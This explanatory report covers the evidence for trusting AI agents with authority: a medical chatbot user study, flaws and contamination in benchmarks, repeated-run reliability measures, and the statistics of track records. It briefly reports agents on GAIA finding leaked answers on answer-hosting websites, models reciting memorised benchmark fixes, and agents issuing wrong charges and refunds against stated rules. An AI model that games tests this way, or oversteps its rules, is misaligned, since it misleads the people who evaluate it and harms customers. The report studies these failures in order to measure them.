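Bean and colleagues directly tested whether language models' medical knowledge helps the people who consult them. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then gave the scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK, who had to choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. Three groups each consulted a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

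| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher. The doctors wrote the scenarios for the study, so the models can't have scored 94.9% by memorising them. Most of the models' knowledge never reached the users' answers.

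Later papers, including *SymptomAI* and *MedRoundsQA*, quote the fall from about 95% to 34.5%. The figures in the right-hand column matter more for a patient's safety, and they fell much less, partly because the models were not very good at that task to begin with. Even with no user involved, Llama 3 was the best of the three models at naming a relevant condition (99.2% of cases) but the worst at recommending the right course of action (48.8%).

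In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, well below their rate when given the full scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information, and only seven of those users supplied more later. The models also made errors. When two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

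The rest of the loss came when users chose among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Of the conditions users put in their final answers, 38.7% were right, hardly better than random selection from the list. An AI system with authority to act by itself would avoid this second loss, because no user would have to choose. It would still be subject to the first, because a system that renews prescriptions, for example, depends on what the patient thinks to mention, just as the chatbots did.

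Bean and colleagues also measured how well examination questions predicted these results. They took 236 questions on the relevant conditions from MedQA, a standard set based on medical licensing exams, and compared each model's score on a scenario's topic with its users' performance on that scenario. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. This is about as direct a test of predictive validity as anyone has made for an AI examination score. But with only three models, the comparison is mostly between topics, so it can't settle whether a model with a much higher overall score would help people more.

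When language models played the patients, they chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, more often than the human participants did. Their results only weakly predicted how people did on the same scenarios, and didn't predict at all how well people named conditions. A developer who tests a medical assistant on simulated patients is therefore likely to overestimate how well it will work with real ones.

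Several features of the study limit how far its results generalise. Participants were paid £2.25 to act out a scenario, without the fear that might make a real patient more or less careful. The medical conditions were common, and people may recognise them unaided. The models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, and Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound.

### What newer studies add

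Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models, but some later work addresses parts of it. Breda and colleagues, most of them at Google, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to describe their symptoms to one of five versions of an AI system. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four asked follow-up questions before giving a diagnosis and were about 28% more accurate on average, judged against the diagnoses participants said a clinician had given them. The system was also more accurate than clinicians who read the same transcripts but could not ask their own questions.

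This is good evidence that a system can recover much of the information that users leave out, if it interviews them. It doesn't show that users would have made better decisions, because the study had no group without AI and counted a diagnosis as correct if it was among the system's top five. Bean and colleagues instead scored what the person decided.

*MedRoundsQA* reports weaker results for AI interviewing. On 60 difficult cases, hospital doctors in training reached the right diagnosis 48% of the time, compared with 27% for AI models, and needed about 40% fewer exchanges. However, the patients were simulated, and the result from Bean and colleagues is a reason for caution about any figure from simulated patients.

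A test's format can change a model's score even when the medical content stays the same. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six frontier models on 60 written cases in several formats. Four of the six scored between 4 and 13 points higher when only the required form of the answer changed. The paper's two studies reached different conclusions about which format produced better results. If a pass mark lies within a dozen points of a model's score, the choice of format may determine whether the model passes.

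Medically trained users get more from the same technology, at least on written cases. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered 70.8% of questions correctly unaided and 82.6% with a model's help. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a larger gain among 68 students, who found the right diagnosis 32.4% of the time without a model and 77.5% with one. A written case already supplies the facts, and medical training helps users judge the model's reply, so both of the losses in the Oxford study should be smaller.

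Results with real patients are more modest. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, who worked with or without AI assistance. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without AI. After statistical adjustment, the estimate favoured the AI group, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The assistance was safe, and any benefit was probably small. Failures were rare in both groups, so better advice could not have prevented many.

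### When an agent remembers

Many agents keep notes between sessions, and recalling these can also look like competence. A human assistant who remembers that a client hates early flights has probably been paying attention and will probably notice other things too. An agent that produces the same fact has shown that its software stored and retrieved a line of text. That is useful and may well reduce errors on repeated tasks, but it doesn't show that the fact is still true or that the agent will apply it at the right moment.

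Old approvals are a particular hazard. If the client agreed to a $300 non-refundable fare in March, the agent's record of that one approval doesn't authorize it to buy such fares in June. A wrong memory entry can also do more damage than a wrong answer, because the agent may act on it in every later session. A better test than asking what the agent remembers would be to change a fact, such as the client's office address, and see whether the agent checks before booking a hotel near the old office.

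Memory also makes the results of any earlier examination harder to use, because an agent with six months of notes behaves differently from the one that took the test, even if the underlying model is the same.

### What a failed examination shows

Examinations are still useful, because a fail can be strong evidence that a system is unfit even where a pass is weak evidence that it is fit. An agent that doesn't know which drugs interact can't safely renew prescriptions, however well it interviews patients. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of the systems a hospital considers are fit for a job, and that 90% of the fit ones and 70% of the unfit ones would pass an examination. A pass would raise the chance that a system is fit from 50% to only about 56%, while a fail would lower it to 25%.

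Some evidence from people supports this asymmetry. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* links weak results in British postgraduate examinations to later disciplinary action. In the study by Tamblyn and colleagues, the quarter of doctors with the lowest communication scores drew 4.26 upheld complaints per 100 years of practice, and the other three quarters drew 2.92, 2.68 and 2.51. Most of the difference lies at the bottom, although the researchers' formal test could not rule out a steady slope. They did find a threshold for the clinical-decision score, above which a higher score made no further difference. Through the middle of the range, complaints rose as scores fell.

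An examination could thus serve as an entry requirement, including in the licensing schemes described in a later section. As models improve, nearly all of them will pass, and a pass will then hardly distinguish between them. A fail should be checked before anyone relies on it, because the model may have given the right answer in the wrong format, or the exam may have covered material the job doesn't require. An agent that only renews blood-pressure prescriptions can work safely without any obstetrics, as long as it can recognise a pregnant patient and pass the case to a doctor.

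## Benchmark scores and repeated-run tests

A benchmark tests an AI system on a fixed set of tasks, much as an employer might ask a job candidate to do a sample of the work rather than rely on an exam alone. The score is the share of tasks the system gets right, often from one attempt at each. In τ-bench, for example, an agent handles customer-service requests such as changing an airline booking. A language model plays the customer, and a program checks whether the company's database ends up in the correct state.

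A benchmark score of 95% means the system failed on 5% of the benchmark's tasks. In the refund rule, p is the failure rate on the shop's own refunds, which can differ from the benchmark rate for several reasons.

### One average for different kinds of work

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran language models twenty times on each of 507 tasks from five kinds of business. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 had similar average success rates, at 66.5% and 65.4%. On travel bookings, however, GPT-5.4 succeeded 68.1% of the time and Claude Opus 5 50.0%, so a hotel chain that chose by the overall average would have picked the worse model for bookings. The older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 68.6% of its attempts at retail tasks but 8.3% of its attempts at car-insurance tasks.

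An average can also make an agent look worse than it is in use, because benchmark designers favour hard tasks, which show the differences between models more clearly. Suppose an agent gets 99% of simple refunds right and 60% of disputed ones. It will score about 80% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, but will get about 97% right in a shop where 95% of refunds are simple.

### Wrong answer keys

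Cuadron and colleagues found in 2025 that 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks contained errors, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore used only the other 26 tasks in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. When they compared the two sets, models scored much better on the clean one, and their stated confidence matched their results more closely. Faulty answer keys had caused correct answers that agents were confident in to be marked wrong.

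Coding benchmarks have the same trouble. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model writes a fix, and the benchmark runs tests on it that the model hasn't seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had requested. About 82 of the 500 problems were therefore nearly impossible to pass honestly, so a perfect programmer might have scored only about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. When scores are that close to the highest achievable score, a difference of a point or two between models is very weak evidence of a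 difference in skill.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks.

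Some of those passes may be undeserved, because tests that check too little accept incomplete work. The engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of its tasks. For a decision about authority, weak tests are more dangerous than overly strict ones, which reject good work. Weak tests make an agent look better than it is, and undeserved authority can do far more harm than needless review.

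### Answers the model has already seen

The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from public projects, so their solutions are public too, and many developers train models on them. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to see what they remembered. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the auditors thought almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of these, it recalled from the software's release notes a setting that the tests required but the problem description didn't mention.

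Agents with web access can also find the answers during the test. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a dashboard that Rabanser and colleagues maintain, lists three leaks they found in their own set-up for GAIA, a benchmark of general research tasks. The agent could open a file that contained the correct answer. Some folder names revealed which benchmark it was working on. In many cases, the agent went straight to a website that hosted the answers. The team closed all three leaks before producing its final results.

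A firm can avoid most of this by building a private test from its own recent cases, although some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed took months to build one.

### Passing the tests and finishing the job

Even a sound test checks only what its designer thought of. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how much such tests miss. Four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 fixes by AI models and decided whether they would merge each one into the project. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written it.

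METR also mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that had passed the automated tests. On average, the models' adjusted acceptance rates were 24 percentage points below their adjusted benchmark scores. The maintainers rejected some fixes over style or project conventions, and others because they broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

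METR doesn't treat this as a limit on what models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would revise the work after comments, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on. But a firm that took a 60% score to mean it could use 60% of the fixes straight away might have been able to use only half that many. METR's evidence is also in some tension with OpenAI's audit over how often the tests are faulty. The maintainers looked at failed fixes for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected acceptable work. OpenAI's sample, however, consisted of problems that a model kept failing, where one would expect more faulty tests.

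Firms often use a language model to judge work that no program can mark, but these judges can miss many failures. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent in a simulated office for a day, with other language models playing its colleagues, and marks it against a list of specific checks. When five models graded the agents' work without the list, four missed more than half of the failures. In the refund rule's terms, their d was below 0.5.

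### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next because language models produce their output partly at random. Researchers therefore run each task several times and report pass@k, the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds at least once in k runs, and pass^k, the share on which it succeeds in all k.

The pass@k score is the right measure for a programmer who can test five versions of a fix and keep one that works. The pass^k score is a better guide for an agent that sends refunds without review, because it gets one attempt at each refund and a good second attempt doesn't recover money sent by mistake in the first.

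If every run has the same chance of success s, and the runs are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k

pass^k = s^k

If an agent has a 90% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding on all eight of eight attempts (pass^8) is about 43%, while its chance of succeeding at least once (pass@8) is almost exactly 100%. A vendor could truthfully report either figure for the same agent.

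Real runs usually aren't independent in this sense, because some tasks are harder than others. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth averages 90%, and so does an agent with a 90% chance on every task. But the first has a pass^8 of 90%, and the second has 43%. Any variation in difficulty between tasks makes pass^k higher than the formula predicts and pass@k lower. Runs can also fail together for reasons unrelated to the task, such as an outage in a booking system.

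The two agents would make mistakes equally often in a shop. If each customer brings a request picked at random, either agent has a 43% chance of serving eight in a row correctly. But the shop can find out which kind of request the first agent always gets wrong, send those to a person, and let the agent handle the rest alone. The second agent could get any request wrong, so the shop would have to review all of its work or accept the mistakes.

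Tests of recent models show large differences of this kind. Barres and colleagues ran each of 100 office tasks three times, and their best agent used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The other rows of the table come from tests by Li and colleagues. The last column is the average multiplied by itself. Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B are open-weight models, which anyone can download.

| Model | Runs per task | Average success | Success in every run | Expected if runs were independent |
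|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 3 | 68.2% | 50.0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.03% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% | under 0.01% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 51.7% | 10.9% | under 0.01% |

Claude Opus 5's average success rate was nine points higher than Kimi-K3's, but the share of tasks it solved in every run was thirty points higher. About 71% of Claude Opus 5's successes came on tasks it never failed, compared with about 31% of Kimi-K3's. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, so a demonstration of only its best attempts would have made it look excellent.

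The 50.0% for GPT-6.2 Astra would be too pessimistic as an estimate for ordinary office work. Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development. They also had 54 professionals do the same workdays, and the average agent did better than the professionals on everything except discretion, where it did no better. (The section on overstepping authority returns to that exception.)

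Two coding agents with similar average scores can suit different users. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming in unfamiliar software, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks on 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on 23.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 got full marks at least once on 47 tasks, against 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra got full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, against 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.1 had the steadiest total score, which barely changed from one run of the benchmark to the next. It was also the least consistent model on individual tasks, but its good and bad results cancelled out in the total. A stable benchmark score therefore doesn't show that an agent will handle a given task the same way twice.

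Models can be inconsistent even on easy tasks. Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) contains 136 groups of four elementary questions, which people find easy. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the top twelve models solved between 99.3% and 100% of the questions at least once. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on the strict measure, answering just over 92% of the groups correctly every time. The inconsistency was concentrated in questions about images, where longer reasoning did little to help, so an agent that reads only text may do better. Still, Astra got about one group in thirteen wrong at some point, which is a poor result on tasks it can plainly do.

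### Twelve measures of reliability

A low pass^k can mean that an agent is erratic or that it isn't very good. Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure reliability separately from average success, using four dimensions taken from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. Consistency means the agent behaves the same way when nothing has changed. Robustness means it copes with small changes. Predictability means its stated confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded. Safety, in their narrow sense, means it breaks few rules and does little harm when it fails.

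The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 clean τ-bench tasks. Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions, with the setting that controls randomness at zero wherever the developer allowed it. The researchers then gave each agent five rewordings of each request, made its tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of its data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. Another language model checked whether the agent had broken any rules.

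Every measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The ranges below come from the tracker as of late November 2026.

| Dimension | Measure | What a high score means | Lowest and highest of 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Runs of a task all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Mix of actions | The agent takes the same kinds of steps each time | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Order of actions | It takes them in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
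| | Resources | Its cost and running time vary little | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | It still succeeds when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | It still succeeds when data formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Wording | It still succeeds when the user rephrases the request | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | Confidence is higher for successes than for failures | 0.54–0.75 |
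| | Brier score | Each confidence figure is close to the actual result | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | The agent breaks none of the stated rules | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm severity | The violations that do happen are minor | 0.39–0.88 |

Each robustness score is an agent's success rate under a changed condition divided by its normal success rate. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks normally and 68% after rewording has a wording score of 68/80, or 0.85. Oddly, most agents in the table coped well with broken tools, but several did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning, as one might replace "cancel my subscription" with "end my plan". This weakness matters more in a shop than it may seem to, because customers rarely phrase a request exactly as a test does.

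### Outcome consistency, step by step

To calculate outcome consistency, take the share of runs that succeed on one task, double it, subtract 1 and square the result. Then average over all the tasks. In symbols, with q for the share of successful runs,

outcome consistency = average of (2q − 1)²

Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, four give (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, and three give 0.04. Five failures also give a score of 1, so an agent that gets 5, 4 and 0 successes on three tasks scores (1 + 0.36 + 1) / 3, or about 0.79.

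The last task counts as perfectly consistent even though the agent never completed it. The measure deliberately works this way because a firm can plan around a failure that always happens, but it should not be read alone. The least accurate agent on Princeton's tracker succeeds on 16.7% of tasks and still scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, mostly because it fails so consistently.

Earlier figures for this measure are too low. The first version of the paper used a formula that gave 0 to every task on which the five runs didn't all agree, so four successes out of five counted the same as three. The researchers corrected the mistake after readers spotted it. *New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan announcing the first version, gave a range of 30% to 75%. The corrected figures in the table replace that range.

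A score of 0.85, near the top of that range, is less impressive than it sounds. An agent would get that score if all its runs had the same result on 77% of tasks and one run in five had a different result on each remaining task.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. To measure it, the researchers sort tasks into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate:

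calibration = 1 − sum of (group's share of tasks × gap between confidence and success rate)

Suppose an agent handles 100 refunds. It is 90% confident about 60 of them and gets 45 (75%) right, a gap of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy. It is 60% confident about the other 40 and gets 26 (65%) right, a gap of 0.05. Its calibration is 1 − (0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05), or 0.89.

Discrimination is the ability of stated confidence to separate successes from failures. Rabanser and colleagues measure it with the AUC, as in the studies of explanations above, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A perfectly calibrated agent can still lack discrimination. Suppose two agents each get 900 of 1,000 refunds right. Agent A's stated confidence is 90% every time. Agent B's is 99.5% for 800 refunds, of which it gets 796 right, and 52% for the other 200, of which it gets 104 right. Both are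 perfectly calibrated, but only B's confidence helps the shop choose which refunds to check.

Under the refund rule, a review costs $2 and catches every error, and each wrong refund costs $200, so review saves money when the failure rate is above 1%. Agent A fails on 10% of refunds and gives no indication of which ones, so the shop must review all 1,000, for $2,000. Agent B fails on only 0.5% of the 800 refunds where its confidence is high. The shop can review only the other 200, which costs $400, and accept four errors among the 800, which cost another $800. The total is $1,200, and 800 refunds go out without waiting for review.

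This makes discrimination unusually valuable, because it can justify more authority for part of the work even when the agent's average is too low to justify it for all of the work. With calibration alone, the shop would know how many errors to expect but not where to look for them. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). Agent A scores 0.91 and agent B about 0.95.

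Agent B's discrimination is about 0.92. None of the 15 agents on the tracker scores above 0.75, and the most accurate one, which succeeds on 80.0% of tasks, scores 0.54. Asking that agent how sure it is would barely help anyone decide what to check. Models' internal confidence did better in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, but those models answered single questions. The agents on the tracker had to judge a long series of actions afterwards and state their confidence as a number.

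### What has improved

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, and Anthropic's Claude models were particularly well calibrated. The newest models from each developer also broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained for calibration and rule compliance, but can't confirm it because the companies don't publish how they train their models.

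Outcome consistency has hardly improved. From run to run, agents tend to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order, and their costs vary widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than older ones. Overall reliability, which averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score, improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

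The researchers conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, though how small depends on how one reads the scale. The lowest-ranked agent on the tracker scores 0.69 overall while succeeding on only 16.7% of tasks, so the scale leaves little room at the top. The highest-ranked agent scores 0.87, which looks only modestly better but is less than half as far from a perfect score. In their post, Rabanser and colleagues admit that a straight line through their early results would reach 100% in three years. They don't expect this to happen, because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before.

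The paper acknowledges other limits. Its two benchmarks cover a narrow slice of what agents do, and the same models could give different results with other software around them. A language model judged the rule violations, so the problem of unreliable judges applies here too. Setting the randomness to zero may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in use. The tests also left out deliberate attacks, and 26 tasks is a small sample for conclusions about customer service.

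The tracker also lacks the latest models. In late November 2026 the newest it covered were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 is any better at recognising its own failures. The newer repeated-run tests show that current models are still inconsistent, but they don't measure discrimination, which a shop would depend on if it wanted to review only the doubtful cases.

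### Would enough capability make these measures redundant?

Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. One may fail on a fixed group of tasks that its users can identify and avoid, and the other on different tasks each time. Measuring reliability separately from accuracy might become a waste of effort if models keep improving, because a system that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can be fully confident without ever being wrong. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect system, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep making the tasks harder.

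The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because the measures aren't fully separate from accuracy even now. As accuracy rises above 50%, so does the lowest possible outcome consistency. An agent that succeeds on half its runs can score anywhere from 0 to 1, but one that succeeds on 95% can't score below 0.81.

The accuracy required depends on the stakes. In their post, Rabanser and colleagues suggest that reliability would no longer be a concern for unsupervised high-stakes work at between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy. The refund rule gives similar figures. With a perfect reviewer, its break-even accuracy was 99.99% for $20,000 refunds but only 99% for $200 ones, whatever the pattern of failures. AI systems could therefore become accurate enough quite soon for work where mistakes are inexpensive and reversible, but much later for work where they are expensive.

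Evidence may also justify giving a system authority over some parts of a job before others. Barres and colleagues compared their results with a broad index of general capability. The correlation was 0.87 for most of their checks, but only 0.30 for checks on keeping information confidential. On this evidence, a firm can't assume that a more capable model will also be more discreet, and would have to test discretion separately.

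### Setting a minimum before the test

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum scores before an agent moves from a trial to real work, with higher minimums where nobody checks the output. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) turns this into a procedure for finance. A firm would run its tests repeatedly, with more runs where results vary or mistakes are more serious. It would set the minimums before the first run, so that nobody could lower them after a disappointing result, and report each measure separately.

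The tracker shows why separate reporting matters. The most accurate agent ranks third of 15 for overall reliability, but its discrimination is only 0.54. A shop that chose this agent for its overall score and let it decide which refunds needed checking would be selecting them almost at random. Setting a minimum for discrimination would prevent this, although the agent might still be a good choice for a shop that reviews every refund.

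Minimum scores also give developers a target. Rabanser and colleagues warn that a developer could raise the scores without fixing the underlying failures. A firm can partly protect itself by writing new tasks for each round of testing and including rewordings and tool failures that the developer hasn't seen.

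## Track records and how much they prove

A firm can avoid many of the problems with benchmarks by recording how often an agent succeeds on the firm's own work. A track record is a count of a system's results on past work under known conditions. Suppose the shop from the earlier examples has a person check every refund for a month, and the agent gets all of them right. Its observed failure rate is zero, but its true failure rate, p, could be higher, and the shop needs to know how much higher.

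### What a clean record rules out

If the agent gets a share p of refunds wrong, and the refunds are independent of each other, the chance of n correct refunds in a row is (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 100 refunds without a mistake, so 100 clean refunds are weak evidence that p is below 1%. Statisticians usually put the upper limit at the failure rate that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

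(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three: after n independent cases with no failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. With a perfect reviewer, the refund rule's break-even was 1% for $200 refunds and 0.01% for $20,000 refunds. The shop would therefore need about 300 clean cases for the smaller refunds and about 30,000 for the larger ones. If it pays ten $20,000 refunds a week, 30,000 cases would take 58 years. (The section on staged permission covers the numerical thresholds that Utah and California have set.)

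The approximation is rough for short records. The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 22% after twelve cases without a failure. Someone who stops checking an agent after a dozen good results has ruled out only agents that fail more than about a fifth of the time.

A mistake doesn't make a record useless, but the shop then needs more cases to reach the same limit.

| Failures in the record | 95% upper limit | Cases needed for a 1% limit |
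|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 475 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 630 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | about 775 |

The shop has to keep every failure in the count. If it restarts the count after each mistake and stops at the first run of 300 clean refunds, it will eventually approve almost any agent. An agent that fails 1.5% of the time will produce such a run after about 6,100 refunds on average, and will have made about 90 mistakes by then.

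### Why 90 out of 100 is better evidence than 9 out of 10

Two agents that have each succeeded 90% of the time can deserve different amounts of authority. Bayesian statistics shows why. It starts with a distribution that describes how likely each possible failure rate is, and updates the distribution as results come in. For success-or-failure records the convenient choice is a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), where a and b work like counts of failures and successes. Beta(1, 1) treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After f failures and s successes, the distribution becomes

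Beta(a + f, b + s)

and the expected failure rate is (a + f) / (a + b + f + s). Starting from Beta(1, 1), nine successes in ten give Beta(2, 10), with an expected failure rate of 2/12, or 16.7%. Ninety successes in a hundred give Beta(11, 91) and an expected rate of 10.8%.

Suppose the shop is deciding about $15 refunds, with a perfect reviewer who still costs $2 a case. Break-even is 2/15, or 13.3%.

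| Record | Expected failure rate | 95% upper limit | Chance that p is above 13.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 correct | 16.7% | 36% | 56% |
| 90 of 100 correct | 10.8% | 16% | 19% |
| 12 of 12 correct | 7.1% | 21% | 16% |

The shop should keep reviewing the agent that succeeded in 9 of 10 cases, but it can let the agent that succeeded in 90 of 100 act alone. The agent that succeeded in all 12 of its cases has the lowest expected failure rate of the three. However, the upper limit on its failure rate is higher than for the agent with 100 cases, because the shop has seen only 12 examples of its work.

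The choice of column also changes how many clean refunds are needed. The refund rule compares average costs, which depend on the expected failure rate. Starting from Beta(1, 1), 99 clean refunds bring that rate below 1%, but it takes about 300 to bring the 95% limit below 1%. The looser standard is reasonable for $200 refunds that the shop can recover. The stricter one makes more sense where mistakes are irreversible, or where the starting distribution is little more than a guess.

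By the same mathematics, starting from a Beta(1, 1) prior, the chance that n clean cases will be followed by another n clean cases is (n + 1) / (2n + 1), or about one half. A shop that has processed 300 clean refunds therefore has about an even chance of at least one mistake in the next 300.

### Evidence from before the trial

Few shops start out knowing nothing about an agent. If the agent has already handled 199 realistic test refunds correctly, and the shop counts each as a real refund, the shop can start from Beta(1, 200). It then needs only about 100 clean cases of its own for a 1% limit. If it counts each test refund as half a real one, it needs about 200.

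That weight is a judgement, and a vendor that set it could make the required trial as short as the vendor liked. Someone with no stake in the result should set the weight before the trial begins. For coding benchmarks it should probably be low, because METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the automated tests.

Some prior evidence suggests that a failure can't happen. The software-reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that good engineering practice is evidence that a program has no faults, but not direct evidence of any particular failure rate. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the code enforcing a spending cap has no bug, and that any bug would let through 1% of oversized refunds. After the cap has blocked 300 oversized refunds in a row, the probability of a bug falls from 10% to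 about 0.5%. But if a bug would let through only one in a million, those 300 tests leave the probability at almost exactly 10%.

### Failures too rare to count

American drivers killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no worse. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. One death along the way would raise the distance to about 435 million miles.

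Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. If their true death rate were 20% lower than the human one, a study would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a 5% improvement, it would need 215 billion. The human rate also changes, and has fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't prove safety by test-driving before release, and recommend pilot schemes and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

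Some other machines face far stricter requirements. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a standard for airliners of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met this standard would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. By the rule of three, demonstrating that a system meets it would take three billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

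Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem, because testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. In one command-and-control system, engineers increased total testing time nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 units to 74,364, but the expected time between failures rose less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

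Littlewood and Strigini returned to the problem in 2011 and noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. The remaining doubt is whether the simulation and the marking are right, a problem AI benchmarks have also had. They rejected a single numerical limit for every system. If nobody can demonstrate the desired reliability, they said, society can either openly accept a lower standard early in a system's life or not use the system. The shop has an easier option. It can cap the size of a refund so that it never has to demonstrate a failure rate of 0.01%.

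### When a record no longer applies

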